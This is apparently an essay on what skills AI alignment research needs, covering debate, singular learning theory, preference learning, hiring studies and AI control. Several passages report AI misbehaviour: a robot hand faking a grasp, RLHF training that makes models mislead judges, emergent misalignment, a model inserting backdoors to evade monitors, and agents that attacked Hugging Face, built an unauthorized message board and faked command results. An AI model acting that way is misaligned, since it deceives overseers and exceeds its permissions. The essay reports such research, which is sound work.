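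Theorists then addressed a problem that an experiment had turned up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the theoretical computer scientist Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computing, even if the dishonest side has vastly more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three, addresses the hidden bad step directly. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability, so it can express doubt without knowing where the flaw is. The first then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The three proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided that the final answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Nobody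 knows how often real arguments meet that condition.

*Debate Is Efficient with Your Time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any problem in roughly the PSPACE class, the judge of a debate only needs to read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the problem gets a thousand times longer, the judge has only a little more to read.

Researchers have also tested whether debate helps real judges rather than the idealized ones in the mathematics. The original paper included a toy experiment in which a classifier judged the identity of a handwritten digit from only six pixels, which the debaters chose. Later experiments mostly used reading comprehension, where the debaters could read a long story and the judge couldn't. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that short debates between people didn't help judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues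 (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let people argue for longer and compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters.

| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
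| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (with a single adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% (no help) | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |

The gains look large, but much of the benefit may come from the debaters quoting a story that the judge hasn't seen. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on mathematics, programming and other tasks where the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. Those tasks are closer to the situation that worries people about superhuman AI.

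Debate has easily passed the second part of the test. Experimenters at several universities and companies work with the idea, and theorists have kept responding to their findings, but it hasn't become an ordinary part of how companies train their models. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* describes the current work at Resolution as a search through the interactive proofs of complexity theory for ideas that would also work for arguments in ordinary language. The gap between the two is still wide, because a paragraph of English can be slightly misleading, whereas a position in a board game is either won or lost.

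### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory may be the example that appeals most to a pure mathematician. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician in Tokyo, began developing it in the 1990s to repair a part of statistics that breaks down for neural networks. He used a theorem from algebraic geometry for which Heisuke Hironaka had received a Fields Medal. Watanabe wasn't working on alignment. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer then at the University of Melbourne, and others later brought the theory into alignment research, and several of them now work with Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023.

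In a neural network, many different parameter settings can give the same predictions, whereas textbook statistics assumes that each setting gives different ones. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, its output depends only on the product ab. If the correct product is zero, the network is exactly right whenever a or b is zero. Plotted with a and b as axes, these settings form a cross. The center of the cross is a singularity, a point where the shape isn't a smooth curve.

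The main quantity in the theory is the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much room there is around a good setting of the weights for other settings that are nearly as good. If the tolerated error is ε, the volume of that region shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. If the error is w² for a single weight w, making the tolerated error a hundred times smaller shrinks the range of acceptable weights tenfold, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the range shrinks only about threefold, and λ is 1/4. A solution with a low λ tolerates a lot of change in its weights, and in that sense it is simple.

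Watanabe proved that ideal Bayesian learning balances accuracy against this kind of simplicity. With n training examples, it favours whichever solution has the lower value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average error of the solution. Here is an invented example with two solutions:

| Training examples | Simple solution (L = 0.11, λ = 5) | Complex solution (L = 0.10, λ = 20) | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
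| 1,000 | 110 + 35 = 145 | 100 + 138 = 238 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 11,000 + 58 = 11,058 | 10,000 + 230 = 10,230 | Complex |

The change comes at about 14,400 examples. The theory therefore predicts that a learner may keep one solution for a while, then switch to another that works quite differently internally. This interests alignment researchers because a model might acquire a new way of doing a task during training without any obvious change in its test scores.

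Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by changing the weights slightly and measuring how much worse the model gets. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) checked their estimator on simplified networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true answer is known. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) then tracked the estimate while training a small language model with about three million weights. They used it to divide the training into stages, and in most of them they could find something specific that the model had learned, such as common pairs of words, then longer phrases, then a mechanism for continuing a sequence from earlier in the text.

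This showed that λ can locate changes inside a model, which is useful, but the researchers looked for an explanation only after the estimate had identified the stage. A 2025 paper by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues came closer to testing the trade-off. They studied small networks that first learn a general method for a family of regression problems, then drop it for one specialised to the problems in their training set. The specialised method is more accurate on those problems and has a higher λ, as one would expect from the theory.

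In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use the theory to control what a model learns. They trained small networks to check whether brackets balance, a task for which several algorithms fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on other inputs. By changing the training data with the help of λ, they could influence which algorithm the network learned. This is the same kind of choice as between running right and reaching the coin, so this may be the theory's most relevant result for alignment so far. But the networks were tiny, and the researchers knew in advance which algorithms were possible.

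Joar Skalse, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that the theory explains less than its supporters think. According to the theory, learning favours solutions with a low λ, but it doesn't explain why those solutions should also work well on new data. One can invent a network in which the simplest settings correspond to absurd rules. Real networks also learn in small steps, by gradient descent, while Watanabe's theorems are about ideal Bayesian learning. Supporters can answer that the experiments have worked better than one would expect from this objection. So far the theory has given a fairly small group of researchers a new measuring tool, which the companies that build the largest models haven't adopted as a standard check.

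### Learning from human preferences

The work that has most clearly changed how people build AI contains the least mathematics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. For example, writing a formula that scores backflips is tedious, but anyone can watch two short clips of a simulated robot and say which looks more like a backflip.

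The method runs in a loop. The system acts, a person compares pairs of clips, and a second network learns to give each clip a score that would explain the person's choices. The system then practises to get a higher score, and the person compares some more clips. The formula that connects scores with choices is one that statisticians have used since the 1950s:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

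If the scores are 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of about 73% that the person will prefer the first clip. If people choose it more often than that, training moves the scores further apart. The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. On a set of standard simulated-robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training with the true score.

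Three of the six authors had trained in theory. Christiano had just finished his doctorate in theoretical computer science. Jan Leike and Shane Legg had written theoretical dissertations under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Amodei was a physicist, and Tom Brown and Miljan Martic were engineers. The theorists chose the problem because they were thinking about how people could direct systems whose goals nobody can write down. They settled it without a new theorem, by running experiments with colleagues who could build things.

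OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Companies have since added other kinds of training and often have an AI make some of the comparisons, but learning from preferences is still a normal part of making a chatbot.

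These cases don't show that theorists do best when they stop doing theory, partly because the cases overlap so much. Christiano had a leading part in ARC, debate and preference learning, and his career may not be typical of theoretical computer scientists. Other choices would also change the list a little, for example by including the method for marking AI-written text that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson devised at OpenAI.

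People disagree more fundamentally about whether preference learning counts as progress in alignment at all. Critics point out that it made language models much more useful, and so more profitable, which probably encouraged companies to develop AI faster. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that although it had sped up AI somewhat, researchers had to get the simplest approach working before they could study how it fails or develop anything better. One such failure had already appeared in OpenAI's early experiments. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Like the owners of the vault, the person comparing the clips could judge only by what the camera showed.

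In a later forum exchange, one critic proposed judging work by whether it would still matter once somebody had solved the rest of the problem. By this standard, most research on current models, including preference learning, is streetlighting, meaning work on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most. An opponent replied that experts once dismissed GPT-2 in much the same way, as a trick that had the appearance of language without the substance, and that nobody could have known then whether it was a step towards more general intelligence. The critic granted that interpretability might eventually handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

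## What other skills and backgrounds does the problem call for?

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, proposes physicists as stronger recruits for alignment. He accuses most AI safety researchers of streetlighting, a term from an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys in a park but searches under a street lamp because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that researchers would soon settle on a paradigm, but he now thinks they are settling on whatever is easy to make progress on, such as debate between AI systems.

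### How a field could end up under the lamp

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond and the photograph. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same amount of time on debate and produces some toy results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has contributed nothing to the problems that matter, but that is hard to measure, and Bob has visible results.

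An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people enter the field, half to work on a hard problem and half on an easy one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 60% of those on the easy one produce results, and the rest leave. After two years, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 180 on the easy one. The numbers would be the same if the easy problem were the important one, and Wentworth accepts this. Selection can therefore explain why people gather on easy problems, but we can't use it to judge whether they are wrong to do so.

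Wentworth also thinks that individuals flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a thief who tampers with the camera makes the theft undetectable, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the camera at all. She can't see where to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Later she may say that she is only after marginal progress, or that near-term AIs will handle the rest. She may also add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it. Wentworth says that people apparently did this very reliably at a workshop where they had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt.

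One reader doubted that researchers flinch, since people who point out a new difficulty usually win respect for it. Another replied that they absolutely do. The disagreement seems hard to settle, because Wentworth expects people who flinch to have a rationalisation ready, so any defence Bob offers can look like further evidence against him. A critic who reviewed the post later called this "armchair psychologizing" and said it was their least favourite kind of post.

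The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for tractable problems. Suppose that solving problem A would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and each new researcher has one chance in 10,000 of solving it. Solving problem B would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, but each researcher has one chance in 20. On average, someone working on B removes 0.005 points of risk and someone working on A removes 0.001, so B is the better choice. However, if a solution to B is worthless until somebody solves A, solving B alone removes no risk. Wentworth believes the easy problems are like this, and his critics believe partial progress adds up. He doesn't try to settle the question in his post, but refers readers to earlier posts for the case against particular research plans.

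Wentworth cited the ILIAD conference as a place where people were making progress on the hard problems. One of its organisers was flattered, but rejected Wentworth's dismissal of everybody else. He finds sparse autoencoders exciting and thinks debate is vitally important. He also suspects that frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour influence policy far more than long conceptual essays do. He believes that mathematical work is neglected and may be crucial, but says it could come too late while ordinary methods succeed. Someone who replied to him agreed that the ordinary work was valuable, but thought that an additional researcher would do more good on the foundations because so few people work on them. This argument for recruiting theorists is much more moderate than Wentworth's and doesn't require dismissing the ordinary work.

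### Why physicists?

Wentworth blames the field's troubles largely on where it recruits. Many recruits have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he describes the members as fairly ordinary science students. He thinks the hard problems call for roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc". He doesn't require the doctorate itself, since he has only an undergraduate degree. But he says that almost no other technical doctorate, including one in machine learning, now gives people comparable general skill.

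In the comments he explained that he meant more than intelligence. Physicists know a lot of applied mathematics from many subjects, so they may notice that a hard alignment problem resembles something familiar and try the tools that work there. Singular learning theory is a good example, although not one he gave. Its formula weighs a solution's accuracy against how many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. A physicist would recognise this as a free energy, the quantity that determines whether water freezes. Ice has lower energy, but the molecules of liquid water can arrange themselves in more ways, and the temperature sets how much that counts. In a neural network, the accurate solution corresponds to ice, the simple solution to liquid water, and adding training data to cooling. So the physicist would expect the network to switch abruptly from the simple solution to the accurate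 one at some point as data is added, and would have some idea what to measure.

Critics complain that mathematicians do something similar, recasting every problem to suit their tools. An organiser of AI safety training said this of Scott Aaronson, arguing that at OpenAI he had used familiar techniques from his old field and hadn't really helped safety. Someone with more tools is more likely to have one that suits the problem, but may also find more ways to force a problem to fit them. Physicists are at least used to discarding a beautiful model when it disagrees with a measurement. That training will help them with today's networks, but less with the far more capable systems that worry Wentworth most, since nobody can measure those yet.

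The training organiser had tried recruiting on intellect alone, with disappointing results, and predicted that a room full of skilled physicists would do badly too. He doubted many would care about the problem, or that those who did would produce good work. A colleague thought this was unfair to Wentworth, who had met physicists willing to do alignment research. The colleague also pointed out that their own organisations had never tried to recruit doctoral students. Ryan Kidd, a physicist who co-directs the training programme MATS, says someone told him in his first month that he would have to find out "what tier of god-tier" he was. He took this to mean that a physics doctorate and three years of running a successful student group didn't qualify him for AI safety research. He doesn't believe anyone needs a doctorate for it.

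Reviewers also said Wentworth was wrong about the background of MATS trainees. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 48% of the programme's 63 trainees in winter 2023–24 were still studying for a degree, and *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* puts postdocs at about 10% of a typical group. So MATS wasn't simply a programme for undergraduates, but few of its trainees held the sort of post Wentworth used as his benchmark. These figures can't settle the dispute, because he cares about skill rather than job titles.

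Wentworth has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, though he thinks a motivated person could do most of it alone with textbooks. He recommends practising on original problems outside AI, because he thinks working on the core of alignment is no longer practice, and solving easier problems in AI will probably just make it more capable.

### Running experiments

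Machine-learning engineers can find out what a training method does to a model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't mention them. When they asked the model selected questions about other subjects, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The team found this while studying something else.

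The researchers could have done little with their surprising result without engineering skill. They had to prepare the data, retrain several models, and build a reliable way to grade thousands of answers. They also had to rule out mundane explanations, such as that any further training on code would have the same effect. Someone who can do all this in a week has many more chances to find something surprising than someone who needs three months, and learns sooner which surprising results are caused by bugs.

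Leopold Aschenbrenner made the general case for experimenters in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He was also enthusiastic there about ARC's tests for dangerous abilities, though he counted these as governance. A researcher quoted by the ILIAD organiser values experiments for a different reason. He disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, but thinks its critics should show that they can do better. In his view, turning an idea into an experiment or a working model helps them persuade others and is one of the main ways to discover that they have been fooling themselves with beautiful philosophy.

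One commenter on Wentworth's post worried that companies select excellent engineers, who can make immediate progress on ready-made problems and so spend little time asking whether those problems matter. This might be a reason to give engineers better problems rather than hire fewer of them. In another discussion, someone argued that alignment researchers increasingly need strong technical skills because they have to work with complicated training systems. A reader replied that this was true of some good alignment research, but far less than half of it.

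### Research taste

Betley and colleagues could have followed up their discovery in dozens of ways. In one follow-up, they trained a model on insecure code again, but this time the user said they wanted it for a computer security class. That model showed no sign of the wider misbehaviour, so the holes in the code couldn't be the whole explanation, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter. Choosing such an informative experiment before knowing the result is a good example of research taste.

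People can practise this to some extent. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, suggests that a researcher write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discuss any disagreements. This can be done in an afternoon, whereas carrying out all the ideas would take years. But the exercise teaches the researcher to predict the mentor's scores, which is very useful only if the mentor has good taste. Otherwise, a whole research group may come to agree with each other without getting better at choosing problems.

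A mathematician has the same difficulty, but can eventually see which problems led to new theorems. People with long experience in alignment still disagree about what good taste is. The critical reviewer thought most of Wentworth's post was a complaint from someone who likes physics-style approaches that the average researcher has different taste. Another reviewer found the post insightful, but disliked its assumption that researchers should start from the big problem and force themselves to face it. This reviewer thought people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and preferred to see alignment as an attempt to understand something scientifically rather than as one enormous problem to solve.

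If that is right, people need some freedom to use their taste. One researcher said they were much happier after giving up the "paper grind", and would have done so sooner if they hadn't depended on short grants that required visible progress. They recommended that anyone with secure funding, such as a doctoral student, do more of their learning at the beginning, because hard problems require deeper understanding than the ones people can finish during a short programme.

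### Philosophical and conceptual work

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the mathematicians behind logical induction, amended MIRI's old slogan, calling alignment more of a philosophical problem than a mathematical one. He thinks someone has to work out what minds are before anyone can pose the right mathematical questions about them. He also finds that pointing capable people at this work doesn't seem to help, though he admits he isn't sure why and could be deluded.

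In the discussion started by the ILIAD organiser, one participant gave an example of what conceptual work is supposed to add. Someone could try to understand arithmetic by tracking the transistors in a pocket calculator. The data would capture everything the calculator does, but the person would do far better to think about numbers and addition. The participant thought much research on the insides of neural networks makes this mistake, because it describes a mind in terms unrelated to what the mind is thinking about.

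A critic answered that to learn why children resemble their parents, people had needed to study genes and molecules as well as noses and eyebrows. The critic also worried that if an AI understood the low-level machinery and people didn't, it could exploit details they had overlooked. The participant replied that such an AI would find something to exploit anyway, so the important thing was to learn how to make one that doesn't want to. Both could be right about different jobs. An engineer may have to examine the transistors to find one hidden defect, but that won't produce a definition of "wants".

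Philosophers may also notice problems before there is anything to test. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital cash, did this in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Most people in alignment ask how to make an AI follow human values. Dai pointed out that human values might themselves break down in unfamiliar conditions, much as a neural network can fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, an obedient AI might offer its owner the power to create new kinds of mind, and ask how many to make and what they should be like. The owner has no relevant experience and may give a terrible answer, which the AI would then carry out, just as it was designed to.

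In 2025 Dai added an argument about which problems to work on. Some are obvious to company directors and governments, who will probably block an AI's release until those problems are solved. Others are too obscure to stop a release. Solving an obvious problem may therefore lead a company to release a system sooner, with all the obscure problems still in it. On this argument, explaining an obscure problem clearly may do more good than solving an obvious one, and a mathematician who is excellent at solving problems might be working on the wrong thing.

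Dai's critics don't always dispute the point about philosophy. *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment, says Dai probably overstated his case against MIRI because he was so intent on showing that people in general, and MIRI in particular, are bad at strategy and philosophy. It also criticizes him for listing many of MIRI's mistakes and leaving readers to work out what followed from them.

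*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argues that independent researchers need to be exceptionally good at the philosophy of science, because the field is pre-paradigmatic and they can't simply copy established methods. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a longer list, including creativity, moving easily between details and the larger picture, and noticing when one is confused. Above all, the commenter wanted people willing to stay confused for years. Albert Einstein, for example, needed about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the theory, and nearly gave up many times.

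Einstein is a biased sample. As another commenter pointed out, plenty of people may have been just as obsessed with ideas that led nowhere, and nobody writes about them. Funders have a related problem, because they can't easily tell ten years of hidden progress from ten years of none. One sceptic said that alignment theorists use words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from refutation. Philosophers can reasonably reply that some questions aren't ready for experiments, but they should then be able to say what would change their minds. Dai's problems are easier to discuss than most because he describes particular ways things could go wrong.

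### Expecting an opponent

The security expert Bruce Schneier described his profession's way of thinking in 2008 with a story about a toy ant farm. The box contained a card, which the buyer mailed to the company with an address to get the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anybody could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone you told it to.

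Unlike most engineers, security specialists ask how someone could make a system misbehave. This is useful in alignment if an AI might try to get round its safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues took this approach in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that a capable model was trying to slip backdoors into the programs it wrote, and asked how a company could still use the model safely with help from a weaker, trusted model and limited human checking.

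In an invented example, an AI writes 1,000 programs, one of which has a backdoor, and the staff have time to read 20. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of finding it. If they instead read the 20 that the trusted model scores as most suspicious, and the bad program is among them half the time, their chance rises to 50%. A security specialist would then play the part of the AI and look for backdoors that the trusted model scores as harmless, perhaps by disguising them as common mistakes. The staff would revise their method, and the specialist would try again. Greenblatt and colleagues tested their methods this way, with one team designing safeguards and another playing the part of the treacherous model.

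Mathematicians may be good at some of this, since they are used to looking for counterexamples. ARC's contest worked on much the same principle. But an attacker can also change the rules, for instance by bribing a guard, while a proof usually starts from a fixed set of rules.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that intuitions from computer security apply poorly to machine learning. A bank's software faces thieves however well the bank wrote it, but an AI will attack its own safeguards only if its training has already gone wrong. Pope would rather people study how training works than assume the AI is an enemy. Others object that control does too little. One commenter under the ILIAD organiser's post called it pointless or possibly harmful, because it makes AI look safer without addressing the real problem. Neither objection rules out having a few people look for holes in a safety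 plan, which is much better than discovering them later.

### Studying the people who judge

Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that many alignment methods depend on facts about people. Irving had proposed one such method, debate, the year before, and it fails if judges reliably prefer the more confident speaker. A complexity theorist can prove what happens with a perfect judge, but not how often real judges make mistakes.

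Language models in 2019 were too weak to debate anything interesting, so Irving and Askell suggested using people in all three roles, with two experts arguing and a non-expert deciding. They wanted to know how good people are at judging, whether training improves them, and whether someone who judges well on one subject also does so on others. They thought social scientists were better placed to answer these questions than machine-learning researchers, who seldom have much experience designing experiments on people.

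The later experiments were worth doing. Theorists learned of the problem of the hidden false step from Barnes and Christiano's trials of debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. Some answers came from before the model was trained on human approval, and others from after. The training made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks, but did not make the model better at either. A researcher who looked only at approval would have thought the model had improved.

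One of the main difficulties, which Irving and Askell raised themselves, is that a judge who copes well with human debaters could still be helpless against a much more persuasive AI. Companies also use AI for a growing share of the judging, which may leave less for people to do. But someone still has to decide whether the AI judges are any good, and that eventually means comparing them with human judges.

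### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several groups investigated, and their published accounts name the skills they used. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system used language models to separate serious alerts from noise, and a pattern among the alerts revealed the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, so they could reconstruct the timeline, find out which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial models refused to help because the log was full of attack code, so they ran an openly available model on their own computers. They also brought in outside forensic specialists.

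OpenAI (2026) divided the work. Advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped it check what the agents had done inside the two companies' networks. The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents had behaved. The non-profits' team was Hjalmar Wijk, Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped pose the problem of the diamond in the vault.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. To check how complete the transcripts were, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that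 the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so they worked out a way to reconstruct it.

The team had to treat its evidence with suspicion because some agents had learned to fake the recorded results of their own commands. It found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small and obvious tests, but the team couldn't rule out subtler fakes. It also looked for signs that agents had deleted or edited messages on the board.

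No one could have read all this in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One investigator semi-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

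Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the team checked the most important claims by hand. They also tried to make the AI agents set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. Even so, they didn't learn about the faked commands until their third visit, and they didn't reach a decent understanding of several other parts of the story until the last day of that visit.

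## What evidence is there about which skills predict useful research?

The arguments for recruiting physicists, engineers or philosophers rest mostly on examples. Nobody has done the study needed to test them, which would measure the skills of a large group of newcomers and check several years later whose alignment research was useful. The closest evidence comes from two interview studies with employers and some observations by people who run training programmes. Economists and psychologists have done much larger studies of mathematicians, doctoral applicants and ordinary employees, but those weren't about alignment.

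### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people about whom the field needed. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each, and promised everyone anonymity. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, sorts people into three types:

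- Connectors link theory with experiments. They decide which experiments are worth running from their own picture of the problem rather than from what colleagues are excited about. Paul Christiano and Alex Turner are examples.
- Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from one result what to try next. Chris Olah is an example.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but do their best work as managers and communicators who help other people get more done.

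Suppose a group suspects that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. A Connector might work out what pattern of behaviour would distinguish this from ordinary mistakes. An Iterator would run forty versions of the test in two weeks and drop the uninformative ones. An Amplifier would notice that two colleagues were duplicating work and persuade a company to try the finished test.

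| Kind of organisation | Types it wanted, most wanted first |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors |

The large companies wanted people to work through a long backlog of experiments. Nearly all their jobs also required excellent programming, because a weak programmer could struggle with their enormous codebases. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's idea and didn't need another Connector with a different one. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few promising topics and fewer speculative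 new agendas. University researchers mostly wanted Iterators too, but they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

A mathematician who wants to spend all day proving theorems is closest to a Connector, but still a poor fit, because most Connectors can also design and run experiments. In a footnote, yams and colleagues add that there are few openings for theory unconnected with current AI methods. A mathematician who enjoys programming could become an Iterator, perhaps after six months or more of training. One who has run a department might make a good Amplifier, the type organisations find easiest to recruit from outside the field.

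Connectors are the hardest to recruit from outside the field. According to yams and colleagues, the best way to get good at reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it, preferably while arguing with others who do the same. Most organisations would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of important ideas. A famous mathematician has such a record, but not in AI, and the interviews don't show whether employers would mind.

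These answers describe vacancies at existing organisations. A commenter pointed out that asking those organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If a new Connector would contribute mainly by founding another organisation, no existing employer will have a vacancy for that person. Someone from MATS replied that the report had deliberately said little about founders.

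Another commenter suspected that employers' needs are a limited guide to impact, because the hundredth person on a topic will find less than the tenth. The lead author answered that many interviewees had wanted something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to look after them and one or two Connectors, which would make Connectors only 2–3% of recruits. But an Anthropic employee objected that the company's interpretability team most wanted managers, so the table simplifies even the needs of the large companies.

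The preference for Iterators also partly reflects whom MATS interviewed. The interviewers concentrated on strongly empirical work because most of the jobs and funding were there. If they had interviewed 31 agent foundations researchers, they would probably have gotten a different answer.

### What changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, this time including a few who worked on policy. John Teichman, who did all the interviews, described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. We can't use it to measure how much demand for any type rose or fell.

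Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs had shown no consistent pattern. Senior engineers were already getting much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they noticed when the AI had designed a program badly, while juniors tended to accept whatever it wrote. Teichman called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

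This would be good news for mathematicians if their research taste is as strong as alkjash believes, but Teichman's interviews don't provide evidence about whether taste formed in mathematics carries over to alignment. The interviews are also about expectations, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, though he thought the three types were still sound.

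His other main finding is less encouraging for outsiders. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise new staff, so they look for recruits who need little supervision. They rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". So a brilliant mathematician with a letter from a Fields medallist might lose a job to a weaker researcher who spent three months working with someone the employer knows. Some employers say even three months isn't always enough to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

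Both MATS studies record which skills employers want, but neither tracked whether new hires with those skills did better research. The employers may well be right about which skills matter, since they see the work every day.

### How training programmes choose people

Training programmes are better placed to study which skills predict useful research, because they test thousands of applicants. Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of those who apply, and together they expect to produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026. They have published mainly on how they choose applicants, and very little on which of their tests worked.

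On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Ryan Kidd described how MATS selects mentors and fellows. About thirty expert advisers assess prospective mentors, and the mentors then choose the fellows. In one round, MATS turned down roughly 80% of the 275 people who applied to be mentors. Some mentors give fellowship applicants a timed programming test, and one sets them a research task that takes about ten hours. Kidd calls the system a "chain of trust" because each decision goes to whoever seems best able to make it.

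The experts interviewed in 2024 had some rules of thumb for recognising talent. If two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and one has produced far more papers of the same quality, yams and colleagues would consider that one the better Iterator. If two people get the same score on a programming test, the quicker one is better. For Connectors, who do conceptual research, a few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence would be enough, but most wanted several experts to talk with the candidate, usually over weeks. These were opinions, and nobody had compared intelligence scores with later work.

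MATS reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. These figures don't show which skills mattered. MATS picks the people who will soonest be able to lead research, not those it could help most, so many of them might have found such jobs anyway. To judge the selection, one would also need to know how many of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected went on to work in AI safety. If three quarters did, the tests distinguished the two groups only slightly. Kidd acknowledges that it is still hard to tell what would have happened without the programme.

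### Does high IQ count for little?

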